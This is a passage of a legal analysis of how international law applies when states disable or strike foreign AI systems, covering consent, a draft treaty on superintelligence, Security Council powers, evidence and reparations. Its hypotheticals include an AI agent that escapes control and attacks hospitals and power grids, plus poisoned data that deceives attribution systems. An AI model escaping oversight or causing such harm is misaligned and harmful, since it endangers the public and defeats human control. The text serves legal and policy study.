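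The consent must come from the state. In the runaway-system case, the company could let foreign engineers into its network, but it cannot waive the host state's sovereignty. The acting state also cannot assume that the government would have agreed if asked. The official who consents must have the authority to do so, which a regional governor, for example, may lack when it comes to admitting foreign forces.

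A government that has lost its capital can still consent to foreign intervention. After a junta overthrew President Kabbah of Sierra Leone in May 1997, he fled to Guinea and asked Nigeria to intervene. Lieblich's *Intervention and Consent* (2011) does not consider this a hard case, because other states still recognised Kabbah as president.

Consent needs no particular form. In 1910 an Indian prisoner named Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British to recapture him. An arbitral tribunal found that France had implicitly consented through the gendarme's conduct. A government planning to enter a foreign data centre should still get a clear statement from a minister, because a local police officer's cooperation is weak evidence of what the state has agreed to.

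Coerced consent is invalid. If the host lets the acting state's hackers in only because that state has unlawfully threatened to bomb the campus, the shutdown has no better legal basis than if the host had refused. If the acting state instead warned that it would respond to a refusal with a lawful countermeasure, the consent would probably still be valid.

If the third state agrees that foreign engineers may freeze 60 infected machines, its consent does not cover freezing the whole building. It also does not cover anything they do to the company's campus in another state, because one state cannot consent for another. And no government can waive the right to life of the people inside a data centre by agreeing to a raid.

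### Changing one's mind in the middle of an operation

A state can generally withdraw its consent to foreign force at any time. The leading case is *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), between the Congo and Uganda. President Laurent Kabila had allowed Ugandan troops into the Congo. In late July 1998 he announced the end of all foreign military presence there, but named only the Rwandans. Uganda argued that the announcement did not cover its troops, and that to withdraw consent the Congo had to formally denounce a protocol the two countries had signed that April. The International Court of Justice held that withdrawal required no particular formalities and that the Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August at the latest, when it accused Uganda of invading.

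Troops who stay after that commit aggression under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition. That part of the definition does not cover hackers working from their own country, but they would still violate the host's sovereignty if they carried on.

Suppose the host in the runaway-system case invites the acting state's hackers in, then withdraws its consent when they have frozen half the infected machines. They have to stop unless the acting state has another legal ground. It may have one, because a host that ends the operation and leaves the agent running is probably breaching its duty of due diligence, which would permit a countermeasure. The acting state could reduce the risk of being stopped halfway by agreeing with the host beforehand on who may call off the operation and how its engineers would hand over the work.

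### The draft treaty on superintelligence

A treaty could settle the question of consent before anyone has a project to protect. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, called in 2023 for a treaty whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

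The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

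Article XII deals with force, under the name "Protective Actions". A party may act when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The main limits are these:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first.
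- It may only aim to prevent superintelligence, and a party may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- The acting party must publish a statement that names the target and says what would end the operation. It may delay the statement for security reasons.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, or once the chips have been surrendered or destroyed.
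- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards.

Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and a government is less likely to cheat if it knows the consequences. Writing the threat down also let them limit it, which is a good reason to do so because nobody can hold an attacker to unwritten conditions.

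Some of the treaty's limits are weak, though. Parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires. The treaty also uses "imminently" differently from the law of self-defence. The word refers to a forbidden training run, so a state does not have to show that an attack is near. If the treaty bound both states in the rival-project case, the acting state would no longer have to predict what the finished system would do. Evidence of an unauthorised training run above the limit could be enough.

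The treaty would also let that state ask for an inspection, which is a better option than a strike. A party must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, which leaves 48 of the 72 hours for a decision. But the Council must approve an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

### Whether such a treaty could make a strike lawful

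The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". The parties cannot widen that right by agreeing among themselves that a training run is as bad as an attack. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations, including the ban on force, prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The draft also cites Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These show that governments carry out such operations, but their legality is at best disputed.

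The better argument for Article XII is that every party has consented in advance. Force that a government agrees to is not force against its state, so there is no breach for a treaty to excuse. But a government caught training a forbidden system will object as soon as it learns of the planned strike. Lieblich, drawing on Yoram Dinstein, concludes that this objection prevails over the treaty. The ban on force is a peremptory norm, so once consent is withdrawn, no treaty can authorise a breach of it. The law professor David Wippman reaches a similar result by reading an implicit right to revoke consent into every agreement of this kind. Other scholars think that consent given in advance is as good as consent given at the time of the strike. Their view would make such treaties much more useful, but it would also let one government give up its successors' protection from attack, and it is hard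 to reconcile with the judgment on Uganda's troops.

The argument for revocation depends on the special status of the ban on force, so it is much weaker for a shutdown that does not amount to force. States can limit their sovereignty by treaty and often do. If a state had agreed that others could lock its chips remotely, and that it could leave the treaty only after 12 months' notice, objecting at the time of the lockout would probably not make it unlawful. The draft's verification rules already allow devices that let the Executive Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance, and its commentary suggests that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Such switches have a far better legal basis than the air strikes in Article XII, and they would work faster.

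A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, so it does not permit action against states that never join. Article XII nevertheless applies to non-parties and to states that have withdrawn. Scher and colleagues compare this with North Korea, which faced UN sanctions in 2006 after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, to which North Korea was still a party. The example supports going to the Council, but it does not show that a treaty's members can enforce it against outsiders by themselves.

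If a court found that Article XII authorised unlawful force against non-parties, the whole agreement could be void, including its limits on training and its inspections. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and they cannot save the rest by removing the offending article. A court would probably look for a milder reading first. The drafters could remove the risk by adding a sentence saying that force against an unwilling state requires either a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authority.

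### Two treaties that already permit intervention

Governments have agreed to emergency intervention in advance. After the bombing of the Torrey Canyon, they adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969). It lets a coastal state act against a damaged ship on the high seas when oil from the ship poses a "grave and imminent danger" to its coast. The state must first consult the country where the ship is registered and notify the owners, and it may consult experts from a list drawn up beforehand. In extreme urgency it can skip these steps. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on how likely and how large the damage would be without it, whether it would work, and how much damage it would do itself. A state that takes disproportionate measures must pay for the excess damage they cause, and either side can take a dispute to conciliation and then arbitration.

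Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act gives it the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. A 2003 amendment would add serious threats to "legitimate order", but it needed 36 ratifications and had only 28 by 2014, according to the Völkerrechtsblog.

| | Draft Article XII | 1969 convention | Article 4(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence | Grave and imminent danger from oil after an accident at sea | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity |
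| Who decides | Any party | The threatened coastal state | The Assembly of heads of state, by consensus or a two-thirds vote |
| Where it applies | Anywhere, including non-parties | The high seas, except against warships and other ships on government service | Member states |
| Check on abuse | Review by the Executive Council | Compensation for excess; conciliation and arbitration | The vote beforehand |

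The 1969 convention is a good model for the runaway-system and third-state cases because it allows action even when no one has attacked or done wrong. An equivalent for AI could let a threatened state isolate an escaped agent on commercial servers, with a list of independent engineers in place of the maritime experts. It should compensate owners more generously, since the owner of a clean server bears less blame than the owner of a leaking tanker. But the convention applies on the high seas, which belong to no state, while every data centre on land is in some state's territory. It also exempts government ships on non-commercial service, and an AI treaty that copied this exemption would not cover the rival-project case.

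Article 4(h) does cover intervention inside a state's territory, but lawyers still disagree about whether it permits force by itself. Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authority, though Amvane thinks the Union could sometimes act without prior authority. *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation* (Svicevic, 2020) identifies the same central difficulty as with Article XII. If a member can withdraw its consent when the Union decides to intervene, Article 4(h) gives the Union no power it did not already have. Even the broadest reading of the article relies on the members' consent, so *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (Opinio Juris, 2018) denies that it supports intervention against states that have not consented.

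When the African Union invoked Article 4(h) over the crisis in Burundi in 2015, it also asked Burundi to agree to a deployment and appealed to the Security Council. It sought this fresh permission even though the article gives it an express right to intervene against mass atrocities, exercised by collective vote. When Svicevic wrote, the Union had never used force under the article. A single government acting under Article XII against a non-member would have a much weaker case for going ahead without fresh permission.

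### The Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force against a state whose only consent is its acceptance of the UN Charter. Under Chapter VII, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The threat need not come from a government. In 2014, for example, the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security. It could make the same finding about an AI agent that nobody controls, or a training run that has not yet harmed anyone, without deciding whether either amounts to an armed attack.

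The Security Council can also order measures short of force. Article 41 lets it order states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", wording from 1945 that would cover a data centre's network connection. In the runaway-system case, the Council could order the host to disconnect the campus, and the host would have to obey even if its own court had not yet held a hearing. In the third-state case, the Council could authorise outsiders to freeze the infected machines, even though the third state has done nothing wrong. An authorised air strike would still have to comply with the law of armed conflict.

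The Council can move quickly when its members want to. In August 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, but it took almost four months to authorise force. In June 1950 it recommended military help for South Korea two days after the North invaded, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. With 18 hours left, the Council could conceivably order the campus to be disconnected, particularly if diplomats have a draft resolution ready, but it is much less likely to authorise an air strike.

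A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on Chapter VII measures, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. Scher and colleagues call the United States and China the centres of most frontier AI development, and both have a veto, so the Council is least able to act against the most advanced projects. It has a better chance of acting against a runaway agent, which can run on ordinary servers in a country without a veto, although a permanent member might still veto action to protect an ally.

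A veto in the Security Council does not give a state the right to act alone. The UN General Assembly can meet in emergency session when a veto blocks the Council, but it can only recommend measures, and most lawyers doubt that a recommendation can make it lawful to use force against a state without its consent.

The veto is the strongest argument for something like Article XII, because a treaty that depended on the Council could fail when its members needed it most. But Article XII presupposes that the United States and China have already agreed to stop superintelligence everywhere. If they had, they could also promise in the treaty not to veto action against a project that inspectors had found in breach. Only Russia, France and the United Kingdom could then veto a resolution against a non-party without breaking that promise, and a strike that the Council approved would not need the host's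 consent. The promise would be less useful if the project were in the United States or China, because a veto cast in breach of it would still count.

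## How the action would be judged afterwards

If the acting state shuts down a foreign AI system without the host's consent or the Security Council's authority, courts and other governments can judge its legal case only afterwards. Court proceedings can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999, and the International Court of Justice did not set the compensation until 2022. In most disputes over force, no court ever rules, and the only judgment comes from governments, through letters, votes and public statements.

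### The letter to the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council "immediately". An ambassador usually does this by writing to the Council's president, and the UN publishes the letter. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green 2015) examined 200 of these reports from 1998 to 2013. Most ran to a page or two, and only three mentioned proportionality. They still met the requirement, because the Charter requires only that a state give notice that it is acting in self-defence. Most governments reported within about a week. The United States took five days to report its strikes on Iran in June 2025, and ten days in 2026.

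Some governments want more detailed letters. Brazil has argued that a state should describe the attack fully enough for others to assess necessity and proportionality (Sievers and Daws, 2019, *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*). To meet that standard in the runaway-system case, the acting state would list the deaths and power cuts, explain how investigators traced the agent to the campus, quote the host's refusals and say what would end the operation. In the rival-project case, the acting state would have no armed attack to describe.

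Most scholars think that a state keeps its right of self-defence even if it fails to report its action to the Security Council, because an aggressor should not benefit from its victim's omission. Governments seem to agree. Green notes that Uganda and Burundi endorsed Kenya's 2011 operation in Somalia, which Kenya never reported. But failing to report can count against a state in court. In its 2005 judgment on the war in the Congo, the International Court of Justice pointed out that Uganda had not reported the events that it claimed required it to defend itself.

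The letter also puts the state's legal claim on record. When the Court examined American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it quoted the self-defence claim from the letters the United States had sent to the Council at the time, although it also had the American lawyers' pleadings.

A state that has only locked some servers faces a dilemma over whether to report this to the Security Council as self-defence. If it does, it implies that the lockout was force, which makes it harder to rely on countermeasures or the plea of necessity. If it does not report the lockout and a court later decides that it was force, the lack of a report is evidence that the state did not believe it was defending itself. The state could tell the Council what it did, justify the lockout as a measure short of force, and claim self-defence only in the alternative.

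Secret sabotage is harder to justify afterwards. Scholars disagree about whether a state can lawfully defend itself in secret. Supporters say a covert operation can be as necessary and proportionate as an open one, while opponents say nobody can check whether it was. If a state poisoned the ministry's training data, denied it for two years and claimed self-defence only after investigators found the evidence, it would convince very few governments.

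### The Council, the General Assembly and other governments

The Security Council has no regular procedure for reviewing these letters. According to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), the members' legal advisers usually discuss a letter informally, but a letter does not automatically lead to a meeting. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025. Sievers and Daws report that a Mexican diplomat complained that he did not know whether the Council did anything with the letters "beyond acting as a filing office".

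The host state would probably demand a Security Council meeting itself. The Council could then order the acting state to stop, which might end that state's right of self-defence. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain argued that only Council measures that work can end the right. The acting state could make the same argument if the Council only called for calm while the AI agent was still attacking hospitals.

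The Council occasionally supports one side's claim. In March 2026, as the Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* notes, it reaffirmed the right of seven countries struck by Iran to defend themselves. But if the acting state is a permanent member or an ally of one, a veto will probably prevent condemnation.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council. The Assembly cannot order a state to pay or withdraw, but its votes show how isolated a government is. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and vetoed a Council resolution on the invasion, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which does not require the acting state's consent.

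Governments' individual statements could have a more lasting effect. Under the law of treaties, later practice that shows agreement among a treaty's members helps to determine what the treaty means, so the first reactions to an AI shutdown would influence the next case. A government that approved of the shutdown should say why, because if it only expressed "understanding", the next state to act could claim its support for something much worse. Saying that it accepted a lockout because patients were dying and the host state had refused to block the agent's traffic would set a narrow precedent.

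### When the International Court of Justice could hear the case

The Court can hear a case only if both states consent, which they can do in three ways. They can agree to bring a particular dispute to the Court after it arises, join a treaty that sends disputes about it to the Court, or each declare in advance that they accept the Court's jurisdiction generally.

ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026) counts 75 states with general declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, after Iceland made one in February 2026. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests, and the United States announced in 1985 that it would end its own, after Nicaragua sued it. China and Russia have no declaration in force.

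Germany, Japan, India, Italy, Canada and Australia have made declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but many of them contain exceptions. Germany excludes disputes about deploying its armed forces abroad, and India excludes disputes about hostilities and self-defence. A state sued by one of these countries can also rely on that country's exceptions. If India sued Britain over an air strike on an Indian data centre, for example, Britain could use India's exception to keep the case out of court.

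A treaty can give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over some disputes that countries' general declarations don't cover. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* gives the example of Nicaragua's case against Germany, in which Nicaragua relied on both countries' general declarations and on a clause in the Genocide Convention. But a treaty clause lets the Court decide only whether a state broke that treaty. No treaty in force covers dangerous AI systems, so a host state would have to find one on trade, aviation or friendship that the shutdown violated. If the United States disabled a Chinese AI project, or China an American one, the Court could probably hear the case only if both governments agreed to it afterwards.

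### What the United States failed to prove in Oil Platforms

Iran used a treaty clause of this kind to sue the United States over attacks on three offshore complexes that belonged to Iran's national oil company. US warships carried out the attacks on 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988 (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). The United States said it was defending itself. Three days before the first attack, a missile had hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. Four days before the second, a mine had badly damaged an American frigate.

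The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States, as the state claiming self-defence. Iran did not have to prove that somebody else, such as Iraq, had fired the missile. The United States produced satellite pictures of launch sites and evidence about other missiles, but the judges found the pictures unclear and the other evidence only suggestive. The evidence on the mine was stronger, because searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

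The United States also had trouble proving that it needed to attack the platforms. It had never complained to Iran about military activity on them, and its forces had attacked one as a "target of opportunity" that nobody had selected beforehand. An acting state should therefore keep a written record of its demands to the host state and be able to explain why it chose the building it attacked.

According to its press release on *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to two that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justified as measures to protect essential American security interests. Iran still received no money. The treaty it sued under protected commerce between the two countries, and the Court found that the attacks had not interrupted any, partly because of an American embargo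 on Iranian oil. A host state that sued under a trade treaty could likewise win the argument about self-defence but lose the case.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the Court for never saying how strong the evidence had to be. The Court has not adopted a fixed standard, though it demands more proof for graver accusations. The acting state in the rival-project case therefore cannot know in advance how much evidence would be enough. However, its analysts' divided forecast is much weaker evidence than the matching serial numbers, which the Court found insufficient in 2003.

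### Secret intelligence and AI tests as evidence

A government that acts on intelligence may be unwilling to reveal it. The Court can ask for documents but cannot force a state to hand them over. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. Secrecy is more damaging for a state claiming self-defence, because that state has the burden of proof and cannot meet it with evidence the judges never see.

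Showing the evidence does not always help either. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intercepted calls and satellite pictures to the Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The invasion is a poor precedent on mistaken self-defence because, as Just Security points out, the United States based its legal case on Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution. But governments remember Powell's presentation and would be more suspicious of another confident briefing about a hidden technology.

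In the Congo case the Court said it treats with caution evidence that a party prepared for the trial or that comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gives special weight to admissions against a state's own interests. In the runaway-system case, the company's admission that it lost control and the host's statement of regret would therefore be some of the acting state's best evidence.

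Tests of an AI system would be harder to use as evidence. If the acting state relied on laboratory trials of a stolen, half-trained copy, the judges would want to know whether the copy matched the system in the host's data centre, who designed the trials, and whether the engineers had left out earlier trials that showed no dangerous behaviour. They would also ask whether the finished system would have had safeguards that the copy lacked. If engineers from a neutral country could repeat the trials and get the same result, the evidence would no longer depend on the acting state's word.

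An AI system's own estimate that an attack was coming would carry even less weight, unless outsiders could check the reasoning and data behind it. A court would probably treat the estimate as a claim that still needed proof, like the false AI-written report about a Chinese ship.

### When the danger was not real

Suppose the acting state bombs the ministry's data centre in the rival-project case, and documents later show that the system was a good but ordinary model. The acting state honestly believed it was preventing an attack on its nuclear forces. Lawyers disagree about whether that belief makes any legal difference.

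Under an *objective standard*, a state's mistaken belief that it was under attack makes no legal difference, because force cannot be necessary to stop an attack that does not exist. Leys takes this view, and cites the legal scholar David Linnan's finding that mistaken self-defence has very little support in precedent or scholarship. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) also argues for strict liability. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said its operator had mistaken the plane for a hostile missile.

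Under a *reasonable-belief standard*, a state does not break the law if it acted in good faith and a careful government with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* judges self-defence by what the state knew at the time. Some state practice also supports this standard. After an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and Britain, France, Brazil and several other countries seemed to agree.

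The law professor Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported a narrower version, which would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot reaction, when the need for self-defence is as instant and overwhelming as Webster's *Caroline* formula requires. This might cover a ship's captain who has a few minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, but it would not cover a government that has 72 hours, analysts who disagree and time to propose a joint pause.

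This narrow version seems the fairest. A general rule that reasonable mistakes are lawful would leave an innocent host country with no right to defend itself, since nobody may use self-defence against a lawful act of self-defence. Its pilots could not lawfully shoot down bombers approaching its data centre. If both governments reasonably misread each other, both could lawfully attack. But a rule that made no allowance for mistakes would treat a captain's reasonable error the same as a reckless one.

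The reasonable-belief standard is harder to meet if software helped make the decision. In the runaway-system case, suppose an automated system traces the attack to the company's campus, but the agent was only routing its traffic through a hacked machine there. To show it had acted reasonably, the acting state would have to prove that its engineers had trained the system on good data, tested it in realistic conditions and tried to deceive it themselves. The inquiry would cover the months of preparation as well as the 18 hours of the emergency. False trails and poisoned data are well-known risks, so the state could hardly call them unforeseeable.

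An error in a forecast is harder to identify than an error about a radar signal. If analysts gave a 20 per cent chance of disaster and the system would have been harmless, their estimate might still have been right, because it allowed an 80 per cent chance of no disaster. Nobody can observe what an unfinished system would have done. For a strike against a future attack, even the objective standard therefore has to rely partly on the evidence that existed at the time. The objective and reasonable-belief standards still differ on facts at the time of the strike, such as whether an order to attack was genuine or forged.

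### A strike that destroys the proof

After a successful strike, the acting state may be unable to prove that the strike was necessary. Leys describes this problem for the Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radar stations by diving into them. If a Harpy detects a threatening radar signal and attacks without sending its data to anyone, the explosion destroys the evidence that justified the attack. Bombing a data centre could likewise destroy the AI system, its records and any plans for its use. If the strike was meant to protect the acting state's power grid and the grid survives, the host state can say that it would have survived anyway.

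On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence, and officials said that a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. Sudan asked the Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this. Tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of the chemical. The US government unfroze the owner's American assets the next year, but it never withdrew its claim or published enough evidence for outsiders to determine whether it was true.

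A state could reduce this problem before it acts. Its hackers could copy the agent and the activity logs, and the state could then give sealed copies to two or three other governments and publish a digital fingerprint of the files in its letter to the Council. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, so investigators could later confirm that nobody had tampered with the copies since the letter. This would not prove that the original files were genuine. Each copy of a dangerous system would also need very secure storage. Freezing the machines preserves far more evidence than bombing them, which is another reason to prefer a lockout.

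A court might also lighten the acting state's burden of proof if the host controls the evidence, as the International Court of Justice did for Britain in the Corfu Channel case. A host that had refused inspectors before the strike would have little basis to object if the court relied on circumstantial evidence. But the acting state's case for a lighter burden would be weaker if it had destroyed evidence by bombing the building when it could have copied the files.

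### What the acting state might have to pay

A state that breaks international law owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what it took, paying for damage it cannot undo, and apologising. The amounts states have paid vary enormously.

| Event | How the claim ended | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| American warship shoots down Iran Air 655 in 1988 and kills 290 people | Settlement in 1996, with no admission of legal liability | $131.8 million to settle several claims, including $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims |
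| Uganda's unlawful war in the Congo, 1998–2003 | Award by the International Court of Justice in 2022 | $325 million |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 | Awards by a commission that the Security Council created | $52.4 billion, with the last payment in 2022 |
| American strike on the al-Shifa factory in 1998 | No international ruling, and US courts dismissed the owner's claims | Nothing |

In the Iran Air settlement, families received $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. The United States expressed deep regret but called the payment voluntary. An acting state that has made a terrible mistake can use such a settlement to compensate families quickly, without waiting for lawyers to agree on the standard for mistakes.

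The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. It estimated the deaths at 10,000 to 15,000, but the evidence did not allow an exact count, so it set a single sum for each category of harm. A host state therefore has its own reasons to preserve evidence, because to claim compensation it would need to show which businesses lost data or trade, how much they lost, and that the shutdown caused the loss.

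A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility does not specify when a state must pay or how much, and the International Law Commission expected the governments involved to negotiate. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that necessity would not remove its duty to compensate Slovakia. In arbitrations over Argentina's financial crisis, one tribunal said that necessity would not cancel compensation, while another held that Argentina owed nothing for the period of the emergency.

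Requiring the acting state to pay compensation is the better rule for an AI shutdown. Suppose the lockout in the runaway-system case costs 4,000 businesses an average of $20,000 each, or $80 million. The acting state chose to impose this loss on people who had done nothing wrong, and the sum is small compared with the collapse of a national grid. It could try to recover some of the money from the company that released the agent. The case for paying would be stronger if it had to disable machines in the third state, because neither that country nor its companies had caused the emergency. A duty to pay would also discourage a government from freezing a whole building when it could freeze only 60 machines.

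### Whether leaders could face trial

Besides any reparation the state must pay, individuals can go to prison for the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the crime to people who can direct a state's political or military action. A president or defence minister might qualify, but an ordinary pilot or hacker would not. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale.

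This filter keeps minor incidents and genuinely disputed cases out of court. All three elements count, and none is enough alone. At the 2010 Kampala conference that agreed on the definition, the United States wanted a statement that using force to prevent atrocities would not be aggression. The other governments did not adopt it, so leaders who act for good reasons have no automatic protection.

An air strike on the campus in the runaway-system case would probably not be a manifest violation, because serious lawyers could argue that it was self-defence. In the rival-project case, the strike would lack a credible legal basis and might kill many of the 300 people on the site, but a single raid on one building is small compared with an invasion. A prosecutor could bring a respectable case but might not win. Honest mistakes may matter more in a prosecution than in a dispute between states. If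 a leader sincerely believed that a forged attack order was real, the prosecution might be unable to prove the necessary knowledge. A leader who knew the facts but thought the strike was legal could not use that defence.

In practice, the limits on the Court's jurisdiction matter more than the definition of aggression. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the Court cannot prosecute aggression by citizens of a country outside the Rome Statute, or aggression on such a country's territory. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not members. Neither an American president who bombed a Chinese data centre nor a Chinese leader who bombed an American one would be tried for aggression in The Hague. Some members are also outside the Court's jurisdiction over aggression because they have not ratified the amendments on it. A conference in July 2025 failed to close these gaps.

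Governments can create a separate court, as Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to do in June 2025 with a special tribunal for Russia's aggression. That agreement took more than three years of full-scale war and broad European support. The victim of a single night's raid could not expect such support. A few countries' own courts can also try aggression, but sitting heads of state normally have immunity there.

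### Illegal but legitimate

A state that loses the legal argument may still hope that others will forgive it. The usual example is NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which the Security Council had not authorised. In 2000 an independent commission under Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a former Swedish minister, called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It considered the bombing legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

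Vidmar recounts that lawyers had been struggling to reach this verdict since the bombing began. Bruno Simma, the future judge, thought only a "thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. Antonio Cassese, a former president of the UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, replied that the line was not thin. He thought the bombing was morally right but plainly unlawful.

The verdict does not give a state a legal defence, so the state remains responsible for the breach and owes reparation. But other governments decide whether to condemn the state, impose sanctions or press for compensation, and they may hold back if they think its action prevented something terrible. Two days after the bombing began, the Security Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian resolution demanding that it stop. This approach, like Vidmar's excuse of necessity, does less damage to the ban on force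 if the state admits the breach.

Vidmar's speeding driver can explain the emergency to a judge, but a state often cannot. In a longer paper, Vidmar calls the lack of a central court with compulsory jurisdiction over such excuses "a potent problem". Without such a court, governments decide whether to accept the excuse, and they tend to excuse friendly states. A powerful state can also withstand being condemned, so the prospect of condemnation restrains it less than it would a weak state.

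Critics fear that each exception to the ban on force will encourage the next. In 2000 the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention as having no basis in the UN Charter. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it sent the Security Council a speech by Vladimir Putin as its explanation, Just Security notes. Putin complained in the speech that NATO had bombed Belgrade in 1999 without the Council's approval. Russia would probably have invaded anyway, and the bombing did not make the invasion any more lawful, but it let Putin make an accusation of hypocrisy that many governments found plausible.

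Fear of AI makes abuse more tempting because the imagined harm can be so large. A leader who believes that a foreign project might kill everyone will consider almost any breach of the law legitimate, and will probably be sincere. The evidence would also be much poorer than in 1999, when hundreds of thousands of people had already fled their homes in Kosovo and international monitors had reported killings. Outsiders could at least count the dead and see the blackout in the runaway-system case, but in the rival-project case they would have only a ruined building and the acting state's account of a disaster that had not happened.

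The acting state's behaviour after the strike could help others tell a real emergency from a pretext. The state could admit the breach, let neutral engineers examine its evidence, pay the victims and consent to a case before the International Court of Justice. None of this would make the strike lawful, and a rich government could treat the payment as the price of eliminating a rival. But a government that had invented the danger would be reluctant to consent to a case, because the Court could find that the danger was not real.
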